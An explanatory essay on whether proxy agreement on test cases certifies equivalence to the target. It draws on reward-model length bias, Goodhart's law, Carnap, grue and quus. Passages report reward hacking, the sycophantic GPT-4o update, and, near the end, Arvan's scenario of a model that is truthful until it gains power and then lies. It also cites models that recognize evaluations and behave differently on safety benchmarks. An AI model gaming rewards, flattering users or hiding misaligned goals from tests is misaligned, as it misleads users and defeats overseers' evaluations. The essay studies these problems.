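# Whether agreement on test cases can certify that a proxy reward or evaluation is equivalent to its target

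## What does it mean for a proxy to match its target?

In machine learning, a proxy is a measurable score that people use in place of the target, the thing they care about but can't easily measure. For example, a company may want a chatbot to give accurate answers, but having a knowledgeable person check every claim is slow and expensive. The company instead trains a second model to predict the checker's verdict and uses those predictions in place of the checks. OpenAI describes the helpfulness or factual accuracy of a response as its true objective, and a model's predictions of human preferences as the proxy objective.

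People usually come to trust a proxy by comparison. They take some test cases (an answer to a question, say, or a stretch of driving), work out the target's verdict on each by whatever slow method they have, and look at whether the proxy gives the same one. Where the verdicts match, proxy and target agree on that case. Agreement can also concern rankings, when both put the same one of two answers on top. All the cases on which the two would differ, tested or not, make up the disagreement region. If T(x) is the target's verdict on a case x and P(x) is the proxy's, the disagreement region is

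D = {x : P(x) ≠ T(x)}.

A perfect result on a test set S establishes that S and D have no case in common. Any stronger conclusion needs a further premise, and most of the difficulty is in identifying that premise and checking whether it holds.

### Reward functions, policies, reward models and benchmarks

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. A reward function scores each step by taking a state of the world and an action and returning a real number, the reward. Training searches for behaviour with a high return, which is the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Designers can seldom write down what they want as a formula, so the reward function they write is typically a proxy for it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate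 a larger stream of human drivers. The target is short commutes for everyone (formally, minus the total commute time of all vehicles), and a designer might choose average speed as the proxy. Higher speeds and shorter commutes go together as long as people drive the way they usually do.

A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in a given state, or how probable each action is. For a language model, the state is roughly the prompt and the action is the response, which is why Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, call the language model under training the policy model. A policy determines which cases come up, but it is not itself a proxy because it doesn't score them. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, visits. Under this definition,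 the two rewards can differ by any amount on states and actions that the base policy rarely or never visits.

When nobody can write the reward as a formula, developers can learn one from people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic recipe. Developers train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses, and use those preferences to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get high numbers. The reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt x, one that people chose (y_c) and one that they rejected (y_r). Training minimises the average of

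−log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r)),

where R is the reward model's score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This quantity shrinks as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. Nothing in it mentions accuracy or helpfulness. So the reward model stands in for human judgement, and human judgement stands in for whatever the judges were trying to assess. OpenAI concedes that this further link can fail too.

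A benchmark is a set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, and its target is an ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the stored one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) also counts the public leaderboard as a component of benchmarks that rank competing models.

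Researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, object that the score only supports an inference about a capability, and that the capability usually has no agreed definition. Bean and colleagues give an example of how a score can fail to reflect an ability. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark made from such an exam may track mathematical skill well on problems of that sort but give little evidence of skill on problems with large numbers. Of the 445 benchmark articles they reviewed, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the score supports claims about the phenomenon being measured.

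### A proxy that scores length

In a toy example, the target gives a correct answer 1 and an incorrect one 0. The proxy gives an answer 1 if it is longer than 200 words and 0 otherwise. To check the proxy, someone gathers 100 answers. The 50 correct ones all happen to be long worked solutions, and the 50 incorrect ones are all short guesses.

| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Target 1, proxy 1: agree (50 test cases) | Target 1, proxy 0: disagree (no test cases) |
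| **Incorrect** | Target 0, proxy 1: disagree (no test cases) | Target 0, proxy 0: agree (50 test cases) |

The proxy agrees with the target on all 100 test cases. The disagreement region is the two cells that contain no test cases, where the proxy is always wrong. The correlation between length and correctness is exactly 1 on the test set. On a set with equal numbers in all four cells, the correlation would be 0 and agreement would be 50%. On a set with only short correct and long incorrect answers, the correlation would be −1. The proxy is the same in each case, so an agreement figure depends on the set of cases as well as the proxy and target, and it may not hold when the cases change.

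Reward models can favor wrong responses that are longer and more elaborate. Liu and colleagues collected prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, and obtained a right and a wrong response to each, mostly from the same language model. They produced each response in three versions (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and measured how often reward models gave the right response the higher score. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the nearly 40 they tested, did so 89.0% of the time when the right response was more elaborate, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong response was more elaborate, which is slightly below chance. In mathematics, that last figure was 28.4%. Scoring by length alone would give roughly 100%, 50% and 0% on the three comparisons, so this reward model does track something besides length. A test set in which the right answers were always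 more elaborate would not have revealed the problem.

One of their examples is almost the same as the toy case. Another reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a short, correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false, and 4.66 to the false sentence with an extra clause on the end.

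Newer reward models have narrowed the gap, though unevenly. *RM-Bench* calls a comparison "easy" when the right response has the richer style and "hard" when the wrong one does. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its best model, trained on a far larger and more carefully curated set of preferences, scores 97.6% on easy comparisons and 93.5% on hard ones. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a much bigger model in the same table, scores 92.1% and 54.0%. The baseline in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model newly trained on an older Skywork preference set, scores only 87.6% and 42.4%.

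Fixing one bias does not eliminate the disagreement region either. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K problems, including a Skywork-Reward-V2 model that scored 86.5% on hard comparisons. It compared an incorrect answer (184 words on average) with a concise correct one (171 words) and with a padded version of the correct one (477 words). All five models showed some bias related to length. Several of the newer ones had a reversed bias, penalizing verbosity enough that a concise wrong answer could outscore a long correct one. A scorer that simply preferred longer answers would get those pairs right.

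### What "the proxy passed" can mean

When someone reports that a proxy passed its tests, the report may carry any of these claims:

- The proxy agreed with the target on these cases.
- The proxy will agree with the target on most similar cases.
- The proxy is the same measure as the target.

That the length proxy agreed on these 100 answers is a matter of record. It requires only that the checker labelled the answers correctly.

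Whether the proxy will agree with its target on similar answers depends on where the new answers come from. If they come from the same source, and that source really does produce almost nothing but long correct and short incorrect answers, the proxy can be expected to agree. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I: a measurement M on a set of models F supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. For a forecast about new cases, they consider it sufficient to assume that the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough. Their discussion of ImageNet, a benchmark for image classification, shows how much a forecast depends on what counts as "similar". When other researchers rebuilt its test set by the original recipe, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept the same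 ranking, so the old scores were a good forecast of ranking but not of accuracy.

In the toy case, the proxy (length) is not the same measure as the target (correctness), and a single short correct answer is enough to show this. A million more long correct answers would not reveal the difference. The question is whether length and correctness merely happen to go together in the cases seen so far (accidental co-extension) or must go together in every possible case (necessary co-extension).

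To certify one of these claims is to guarantee it under stated assumptions. For sameness, the guarantee would be that, under those assumptions, any proxy that agrees with the target on these cases agrees with it everywhere. Evidence is weaker, since it only makes a claim more likely. Suppose the checker cannot see how the proxy works. Agreement on the 100 answers is evidence against a proxy that decides by coin toss, which would match the target on all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But it doesn't help the checker decide between a proxy that scores correctness and one that scores length. Either would match the target on this test set with probability 1, so a checker who began with even odds between the two should end with even odds. If the checker had good grounds for assuming that the proxy must be one or the other, then testing it on one short correct answer would settle the question and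 count as a certificate, because the assumption would already have ruled out every other proxy.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study attempts to remove a bias, such as a bias towards length, from a reward model. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of audit cases can in general distinguish a successful repair from one that has shifted the bias to another feature, even if the auditor knows the true reward. With extra measurements on the outputs that a language model produces after training against the reward model, an auditor can certify "no substitution within the measured panel", but this does not rule out a shift to features that nobody measured.

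### What the proxy is for

How much agreement is enough depends on how the proxy will be used. If it only has to score a fixed set of answers, and someone has already checked its score on each one, agreement on those answers is enough. The length proxy marks all 100 answers correctly, even though length is a bad reason for giving those marks.

Scoring new answers of the same kind is more demanding, but an imperfect proxy can still be good enough. If the next 1,000 answers consist of 470 long correct, 450 short incorrect, 50 short correct and 30 long incorrect ones, the proxy marks the last 80 wrongly. That 8% error rate might be tolerable for a rough survey but not for an exam. The proxy is also useful as a filter, since 94% of the 500 long answers are correct, compared with 52% of all 1,000.

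Optimisation changes the cases themselves. Suppose developers train the language model to score highly on the proxy. Padding a wrong answer is easier than correcting it, so the easiest way to a high score is to make every answer long. If the model pads all its short answers and changes nothing else, the average proxy score doubles from 0.50 to 1.00, while the share of correct answers stays at 52%. Agreement falls from 92% to 52%, because the proxy and target now disagree on 450 answers where they used to agree. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a worse outcome, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the target. This is the kind of failure people have in mind when they cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

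On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model endorsed nearly anything a user wrote, including one user's claim to be both a god and a prophet, and OpenAI withdrew the update on 28 April. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that the training run behind the update had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics.

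## How do properties that must go together differ from ones that merely do?

Length and correctness matched on 100 answers, but one short correct answer would have ended the match. By contrast, nobody will ever find a married bachelor, because the definition of "bachelor" rules one out. Philosophers developed a vocabulary for these differences, mostly while studying what words mean. It applies to pass-or-fail proxies with little change, because a proxy that gives every case a 1 or a 0 works like a predicate, which is true of some cases and false of the rest.

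### Extension and intension

The extension of a general term is the class of everything the term is true of. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) offers "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" as terms that are perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, no one could tell from a complete list of these creatures which term was used to compile it. Quine was right to say "perhaps," because the match fails for at least a few people. Dialysis can keep a patient alive after surgeons remove both kidneys, a kind of case that did not exist until medicine created it.

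Four years earlier, the logician Rudolf Carnap had made both sides of this contrast precise in *Meaning and Necessity*. For him, a predicate's extension is the class of individuals it applies to, and its intension is the property it expresses. Two predicates have the same extension if they hold for the same individuals, and the same intension if the rules of the language alone guarantee that they do.

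Carnap uses state-descriptions to say what such a guarantee amounts to. A state-description contains, for each of the simplest sentences in a language (such as "Scott is human"), either that sentence or its negation. Each state-description gives one complete way things could be, and exactly one of them is true. Suppose a small language has names for two creatures and the predicates "has a heart" and "has a kidney". It has four such sentences and so 2⁴ = 16 state-descriptions. The predicates hold for the same creatures in only 4 of the 16, those in which each creature has both organs or neither. If one of those four describes the actual world, the predicates share an extension. To share an intension, they would have to match in all 16. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, David Lewis later credited Carnap with the idea of treating an intension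 as a function that determines an extension. Given a possible world, the function returns the class of things that have the property there.

A proxy's extension is the class of cases it passes, and a test set reveals part of that class. Its intension also covers the cases it would pass if people wrote different answers or the world changed in some other way. Someone who calls a proxy the same measure as its target is claiming that the two have the same intension.

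Quine distrusted intensions. He argued that nobody had explained "true by virtue of meaning" without relying on notions, such as sameness of meaning, that need explaining just as much. His doubts matter most for properties that supposedly go together by definition. There is also a distinction in science between laws of nature and regularities that just happen to hold.

### Accidents and laws

If everyone in a room is seated, then "everyone here is seated" is true, but it is not a law, because anyone could stand up. Whether a statement concerns a particular place does not settle whether it is an accident or a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* shows this with two statements it credits to Bas van Fraassen, that every sphere of gold is less than a mile across and that every sphere of uranium is.

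Presumably no sphere of gold or uranium anywhere has ever been a mile wide, or ever will be. Only a shortage of gold, or of interest, prevents a gold sphere that large, but a uranium sphere can never reach that size because it would exceed its critical mass and start a runaway chain reaction long before then.

Philosophers disagree about what makes the uranium statement a law, and van Fraassen thinks there are no laws. For Lewis, laws are the statements that belong to every true deductive system with the best balance of simplicity and strength. Quantum theory plausibly belongs to such a system and, together with facts about uranium, rules out the giant sphere. Adding the gold statement would make the system less simple and hardly any stronger. David Armstrong held instead that a law is a relation of necessitation between properties, so that being uranium necessitates being under a mile across.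 Lewis answered that calling the relation "necessitation" doesn't explain how it could make one property accompany another.

Someone who relies on a regularity can leave this dispute open and ask which changes the regularity would hold under. The gold statement could become false if people gathered enough gold, while the uranium statement would stay true however much uranium they gathered. Many useful regularities hold under some changes but not others. The encyclopedia article *Laws, Scientific* describes the relation between the position of a car's pedal and the car's maximum speed, which is accidental because it depends on that car's engine. A driver can still use it to work out what the maximum speed would have been with the pedal half an inch from the floor, but not after certain changes to the engine. Even a statement about gold holds under some changes, since all gold cubes would still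 have been smaller than a cubic mile if someone had worn a different shirt today.

### The grades of co-extension

Two properties are co-extensive over a range of cases when every case in the range has both properties or neither. The statements about spheres run only one way, from being a sphere of some metal to being small, but any one-way statement yields a co-extensive pair. If all gold spheres are less than a mile across, then being a gold sphere is co-extensive with being a gold sphere less than a mile across. The grades differ in how wide a range of cases the co-extension covers.

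| Range | Example of a co-extensive pair | What would separate the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Observed cases | Being long and being correct, among the 100 test answers | One more answer of the right kind |
| All actual cases | Being a gold sphere and being a gold sphere under a mile across | Enough gold, and someone who wants to cast it |
| All physically possible cases | Being a uranium sphere and being a uranium sphere under a mile across | Different laws of nature |
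| All metaphysically possible cases | Being water and being H₂O | Nothing, although chemists had to discover the match |
| All cases that logic and definitions allow | Being a bachelor and being an unmarried man | Only a change in what the words mean |

"Actual" covers the past, the present and the future, so the top two rows describe quite different conditions. *Coextension and Identity* (Guigon, 2015) gives an example of a temporary match, in which the red things at present are exactly the spicy things, but one of them will later turn brown and stay spicy. Similarly, a proxy that matched its target when someone checked it a year ago may no longer match.

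A case is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Metaphysical possibility is wider and includes ways the world could have been under other laws. On the usual view, nothing could have been water without being H₂O, even though people had to learn this from chemistry and not from the definition of "water". The encyclopedia article *Modality, Philosophy and Metaphysics of* calls the existence of this grade, between physical and logical possibility, "somewhat more controversial" than that of the other grades.

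Each range in the table includes the ones above it, so a match that holds by definition also holds at every other grade. A match on observed cases doesn't guarantee a match at any grade below it, and tests can only supply observed cases. Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke posed well-known puzzles about whether any finite number of such cases can settle which rule produced the verdicts.

### Triangular and trilateral

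Some properties seem different even though they coincide in every possible case. A closed, straight-sided figure is triangular if it has three angles and trilateral if it has three sides. No figure could be one without being the other, yet saying that a figure has three angles seems different from saying that it has three sides.

Elliott Sober argued in 1982 that being a closed, straight-sided figure with three angles and being one with three sides are different properties, because a machine can respond to one and not the other. Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, reconstructs the machine, which has two detectors in a row. The first releases only pieces of wire that form closed, straight-sided figures. These pass to the second, which releases only things with three angles. The second detector does not respond to sides. On its own, it would release an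 open figure with four sides, which has three angles, and even three separate wires with one bend each. When a triangular wire passes through both detectors, Sober holds that it came out because it was a closed, straight-sided figure with three angles, not because it was one with three sides. If the two properties differ in what they cause, they can't be the same property.

Marshall rejects this, arguing that once the wire is in the angle detector, only its having three angles affects the output, and its being closed and straight-sided is as irrelevant as its being blue. The wire's earlier shape and its angles may cause the output together, but Sober needs a single cause, the wire's being a closed, straight-sided figure with three angles. Marshall argues that nobody can justify counting this as a cause while denying that the wire's being a closed, straight-sided figure with three sides is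 also a cause.

Whoever is right, the machine shows that a proxy's reliability can depend on which inputs reach it. Counting angles is a bad way to test for three sides if some of the figures may be open. But if a detector first lets through only closed, straight-sided figures, the same test is always correct, as a matter of geometry.

Sober attacks the general principle that properties are identical if and only if they are necessarily co-extensive. Philosophers still argue about it, and Fine and Williamson (2026) take opposite sides in *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism*. Timothy Williamson defends the principle as simple and well understood, and warns that finer distinctions often come from mistaking a difference between words for a difference in the world. For example, "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds right and "because furze is furze" sounds wrong, although "furze"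 and "gorse" name the same plant. Kit Fine rejects the principle, and adds that we might need finer distinctions in language even if reality contained none. "Johnny is having ice cream" is necessarily equivalent to "Johnny is having ice cream, or he is having ice cream and chocolate". But if Johnny may have ice cream, it does not seem to follow that he may have the chocolate too.

### Jackson's argument about right and wrong

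In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Frank Jackson used the same principle to attack moral non-naturalism, the view that rightness is a property of its own kind, distinct from every property that natural science or ordinary description could pick out. Jackson and Pettit (1995), in *Comments On Van Roojen*, had set out the core of the argument a few years before. In the version that Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, gives, it goes roughly as follows:

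1. Two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some descriptive respect.
2. Every possible right act has a complete description in non-moral terms, including its relations to everything else in its world. Call these descriptions D₁, D₂ and so on.
3. Every possible right act satisfies the predicate "is D₁ or D₂ or …". No other act does, because it would then match a right act in every descriptive respect without being right.
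4. Rightness is therefore necessarily co-extensive with a descriptive property.
5. Necessarily co-extensive properties are identical, so rightness is a descriptive property.

Critics have disputed almost every part of this argument. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, argues that Jackson's premise is too weak to show that the moral and descriptive properties are co-extensive. The premise is only that whole worlds that match descriptively also match morally, and the stronger premises that would show co-extension are more open to doubt. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, questions whether the moral property's dependence on descriptive ones makes it descriptive. On his view, the long predicate might match rightness in every case because it ascribes a moral property.

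Most of the dispute concerns the final step from co-extension to identity. Non-naturalists offer counterexamples, such as the pair of properties being the only even prime number and being the positive square root of 4. Jackson and his defender Bart Streumer reply that these are one property under two descriptions, and that treating every such pair as two properties would leave us with absurdly many. Non-naturalists answer that they need only some of the pairs to be distinct. Jackson and Pettit themselves said that the co-extension did not prove identity, though they thought it made a very strong case for it.

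Suikkanen tries to get past the clash of intuitions by applying Leibniz's law, which says that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Non-naturalists believe that we can discover rightness by moral reflection, and that an act is right because of some of its features rather than all of them. Neither seems true of Jackson's long disjunction. A defender of Jackson could reply that a property is only a function from possible worlds to sets of objects, in which case functions with the same values can't differ in this way. But that theory of properties is controversial, and Suikkanen concludes that Jackson's argument either needs a separate defence of it or assumes its own conclusion. This seems fair, because the construction establishes co-extension at most and gives no new reason to believe that co-extensive properties are identical.

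None of this matters to someone who only wants correct scores. If proxy and target are necessarily co-extensive, neither testing nor optimisation could find a case where they disagree. The argument also shows that knowing a perfect proxy exists can be of little help. "Is D₁ or D₂ or …" would grade every act correctly, but it may be infinitely long, and anyone compiling it would already need to know which acts are right.

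### Three ways to make length match correctness

The length proxy disagrees with its target in two cells of the earlier table, the ones for short correct answers and long incorrect answers. Those cells could be empty for very different reasons.

Suppose only two people ever write answers. One knows the subject and shows her working, so her answers are long and correct. The other writes short, wrong guesses. Length and correctness then match in every actual case, but only by accident, as with the gold spheres. A third contributor who knew the subject and wrote tersely would break the match.

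Now suppose that a program writes the answers. It searches for a proof and, if it finds one, prints it in full, which takes more than 200 words. Otherwise it prints "no solution", which the checker marks as incorrect. The match between length and correctness now has a cause and would hold on new questions of the same sort, but it would break if a developer shortened the printout. Like the link between the pedal and the car's speed, this regularity is not physically necessary, because no law of nature prevents anyone from writing a short correct answer.

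With some questions, one of the two cells where correctness and length disagree must be empty. If a question asks for the first 300 prime numbers, and each number counts as a word, no correct answer can have 200 words or fewer. But a long list can still contain a mistake, so the cell for long, incorrect answers may not be empty.

The examiner could make length and correctness match by definition, by announcing that "correct" will now mean "longer than 200 words". The two could then never differ in any possible case, but the target would have changed, and the match would not help anyone who wanted to know whether the answers were true. Quine describes a respectable version of this. When philosophers and scientists sharpen a vague term, they need the new definition to preserve the old usage only in contexts that are already clear, and two definitions can be interchangeable in those contexts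 and "diverge elsewhere". A researcher who defines reasoning ability as a high score on some benchmark makes this kind of choice.

The original 100 answers could look identical under the two authors, the program or the new definition. To tell which arrangement is in place, someone has to examine how the answers and verdicts are produced, or change one feature of an answer and see whether the score changes as it should.

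### How much necessity a proxy needs

A proxy can be good enough without matching its target in every possible case. What it needs depends on the situations that its use can bring about. If C is the set of cases that can arise in a given use, and D is the disagreement region, then the proxy will make no mistakes in that use as long as

D ∩ C = ∅.

This is still a kind of necessity, but it covers fewer possible worlds. Kment (2017), in *Notes to Varieties of Modality*, explains how to define a weaker necessity from a stronger one by considering only the worlds where certain propositions are true. Williamson similarly understands "would" as a very local necessity that covers the worlds relevant in the context.

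The car shows why the range should depend on the use. For a driver, C includes every position of the pedal but no changes to the engine, so the pedal is a good guide to maximum speed. The same pedal is not a good guide for a mechanic who is about to modify the engine, because C must then include changes to the engine. In the traffic example from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, average speed can likewise serve someone who only monitors ordinary traffic, but not necessarily someone who trains self-driving cars to raise it.

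We say "can bring about" rather than "does bring about" because someone deciding whether to use a proxy doesn't yet know which cases will arise. Quine remarks that for most purposes we need nothing closer to sameness of meaning than agreement in extension, and in hindsight, agreement on every case that arose is indeed enough to avoid errors. Beforehand, though, the person has to consider which cases could arise if they used the proxy. Their decision also affects which cases arise, since people write longer answers once they learn that length earns marks.

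A proxy used for scoring therefore never has to match its target outside the physically possible cases, because no amount of optimisation can give the grader an answer whose existence would violate the laws of nature.

The condition is stricter than some uses need, such as the rough survey that could tolerate an 8% error rate. Those uses depend on how often the disagreements occur and how serious their consequences are.

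Necessary co-extension is also too weak for a use that depends on more than the score, so it may not be enough if the proxy supplies reasons or instructions as well as marks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of a job applicant who hears either that the chance of success is 40% or that the chance of failure is 60%. The statements are necessarily equivalent, but people are more inclined to expect a good outcome when they hear the chance of success. Likewise, a geometry teacher who counts angles will mark every closed straight-sided figure as correctly as one who counts sides, but may give pupils a different explanation of their mistakes.

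In practice, the hardest problem is that people often don't know what C contains. A driver has a fair idea of what a pedal can do, but a developer who trains a language model against a reward model usually can't list the responses that training might produce. It can then make sense to aim for a higher grade of match than the use strictly needs, because a match that holds by geometry or logic doesn't depend on predicting the cases. The builder of Sober's machine doesn't need to predict what shapes people will put into it, because the detector at the entrance admits only closed, straight-sided figures, and any such figure with three angles also has three sides.

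## Can a finite record of agreement fix which rule is being followed?

The 100 answers fitted a rule that scores correctness and a rule that scores length equally well. One short correct answer would have separated these two rules, but no finite record, however varied, can rule out every rival. Nelson Goodman in 1955 and Saul Kripke in 1982 each found a way to construct, for any such record, a rival rule that fits it.

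### Grue

Goodman called a thing "grue" if someone observes it before a time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Let t be the end of 2030. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far was green, and also grue, because the examinations all took place before t. If these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" just by being instances of it, they give the same support to "all emeralds are grue". But an emerald first dug up in 2031 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

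The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but whether a definition has to do so depends on which words are taken as basic. Goodman shows this with a second predicate, "bleen", which applies to a thing if it is observed before t and is blue, or if it is not observed before t and is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen", and would think "green" was the contrived word. Rejecting "grue" as contrived therefore requires a reason to prefer one vocabulary to the other, and observing emeralds doesn't provide that reason.

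The same construction works for proxies. A program that scores answers by correctness until the end of 2030 and by length after that will pass every test of correctness run this year.

### Quus

Kripke's example is arithmetical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives his definition of a function called quaddition, or quus:

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57,
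x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise.

Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers below 57.

| Problem | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 56 and 57 | 113 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

She could have added all 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs of whole numbers below 57, counting zero, and every answer would have fit both functions. Now someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic replies that she has always used "+" to mean quus, so to keep using the sign as before, she should say 5. If she had added larger numbers before, the sceptic would have picked a higher threshold.

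The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, and disputes only which function the speaker meant by "+". She might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. But she has only counted small heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as he reinterpreted "+".

### Missing evidence and missing facts

Goodman's puzzle concerns evidence. The emerald in the ground already has a color, but past observations don't settle which general rule it conforms to. Kripke's sceptic argues for a stronger conclusion. He grants that the woman perfectly remembers everything she has said and done, and that she knows her own mind completely. If she still can't point to anything that made her "+" mean plus and not quus, he infers that no such fact exists. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,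 2022) treats this as an argument about what exists, not what we can know, though Hannah Ginsborg defends a reading on which it concerns knowledge.

Someone testing a proxy mainly faces Goodman's problem. If the proxy is an ordinary deterministic program, it has a definite output for 68 and 57 whether or not anyone ever runs it on those inputs, so there is a fact to find out. Kripke's problem is more serious for the target, which is often defined only by what people mean by a word such as "helpful".

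### Replies to the puzzles

The fact that addition is simpler than quaddition does little to answer Kripke. People generally do well by preferring simple hypotheses, but while simplicity can help someone choose between hypotheses about a fact, it can't supply the fact if there is none. Kripke and Crispin Wright also point out that people don't normally work out what they mean by "+" by looking for the best explanation of their past behavior.

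A tester, however, is trying to infer another person's or system's rule from its behavior, so simplicity is a reasonable guide. But a learning system may find different rules simple than a person would, and then a preference for simple rules makes the problem worse. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier trained to tell pictures of wolves on snow from pictures of foxes on grass. A person would assume that the rule concerned the animals, but telling white from green is easier, and the classifier may do that instead. The paper also cites a real system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in medical images but was actually detecting the chest drains used to treat them.

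David Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that their instances really resemble one another, and that this naturalness helps determine what people mean. All cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding aren't, and in his words "quadding is worse by a disjunction". On this view, the woman means addition because it is the most natural candidate that fits her usage. Paul Boghossian objects that he sees no single notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another worry is that if meaning depends on objective naturalness, it is hard to see why people are usually the authority on what they mean.

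Even if Lewis is right, his proposal would do little to help the checker with the 100 answers. It would exclude "correct until 2030, then long", but it would favor length over correctness if length is the more natural property. It probably is, because correctness covers things as different as historical dates, proofs and cooking times.

Another reply is that the woman would have said 125 if anyone had asked her earlier, and perhaps this disposition makes it true that she meant plus. The sceptic can then move the threshold above any number she could take in before she died. Simon Blackburn compares her to a glass, which we call fragile even on Alpha Centauri, where no one will ever drop it. Boghossian answers that the glass could be there without changing, but someone who could add those enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe and would no longer be much like her. People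 are also disposed to make mistakes. If Smith always forgets to carry, he will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and a simple dispositional theory implies that 28 is correct given what he means. Jared Warren tries to solve this by counting only the answers people give when they are clear-headed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a person who meant some quus-like function, and kept getting it wrong, could give the same clear-headed answers.

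Neither difficulty matters much for a proxy. Numbers too large for anyone to enter cannot arise in use, and a grader that forgets to carry is a bad grader whatever function someone says it is computing. The tester wants to know how the proxy is disposed to score the cases that can arise, but a list of past scores covers only some of them.

The remaining reply appeals to the mechanism that produces the answers. Kripke objected that real machines have limits and faults. A calculator with an eight-digit display shows an error for 99,999,999 + 1. It might be an adding machine that has run out of room, or a machine that works perfectly and computes a function whose value at that point is "error". To choose between these descriptions, we have to know what its designers meant, which is the sort of fact the sceptic denies. But an engineer who understands the circuit can predict what the display will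 show without settling this, and a tester needs only that prediction. I therefore expect this to be the best of these replies for proxies, as long as someone can read the mechanism, which is much harder for a trained network than for a calculator.

### Arvan's argument about language models

In an opinion article for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) uses these puzzles to argue that nobody can reliably align a language model with human values. He compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. All data from before that date fit both functions. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later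 one.

Arvan makes the same point about any goal that developers give a model, such as doing what is best for humanity. A model could learn a "misaligned" interpretation of the goal that fits every test so far. He thinks studying a model's inner workings doesn't help either, since researchers can observe them in only a tiny fraction of the situations the model might meet.

He mistakenly describes the possible prompts as uncountably many. Their number is finite, because a model's prompts have a maximum length and are made from a finite vocabulary. But the argument requires only more cases than anyone can check, and a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces gives about 10⁴⁷ prompts that are ten pieces long.

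A more serious objection is that the same reasoning would rule out all induction. Every observation of gravity so far is consistent with gravity stopping in 2027, or in 2028, but no one concludes that reliable bridges are impossible to build. Arvan recommends controlling AI as we control people, through policing and social incentives. By the same reasoning, this remedy would also fail, because it works only if people who have responded to incentives in the past continue to do so.

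Arvan answers that models are different from nature. Simple hypotheses have served us well for falling objects, but training can give a model complicated dispositions that no one intended. He adds that models, unlike falling objects, can recognize tests and give the responses they expect to satisfy the experimenters, and that hiding a misaligned goal is a good strategy for achieving it. An experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, cited in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), provides some support for part of this argument. Models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks.

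This is a good reason to distrust certain tests, but it is a different argument from the one about infinitely many functions. It depends on how often models recognize tests and how they behave when they do, and researchers can investigate both.

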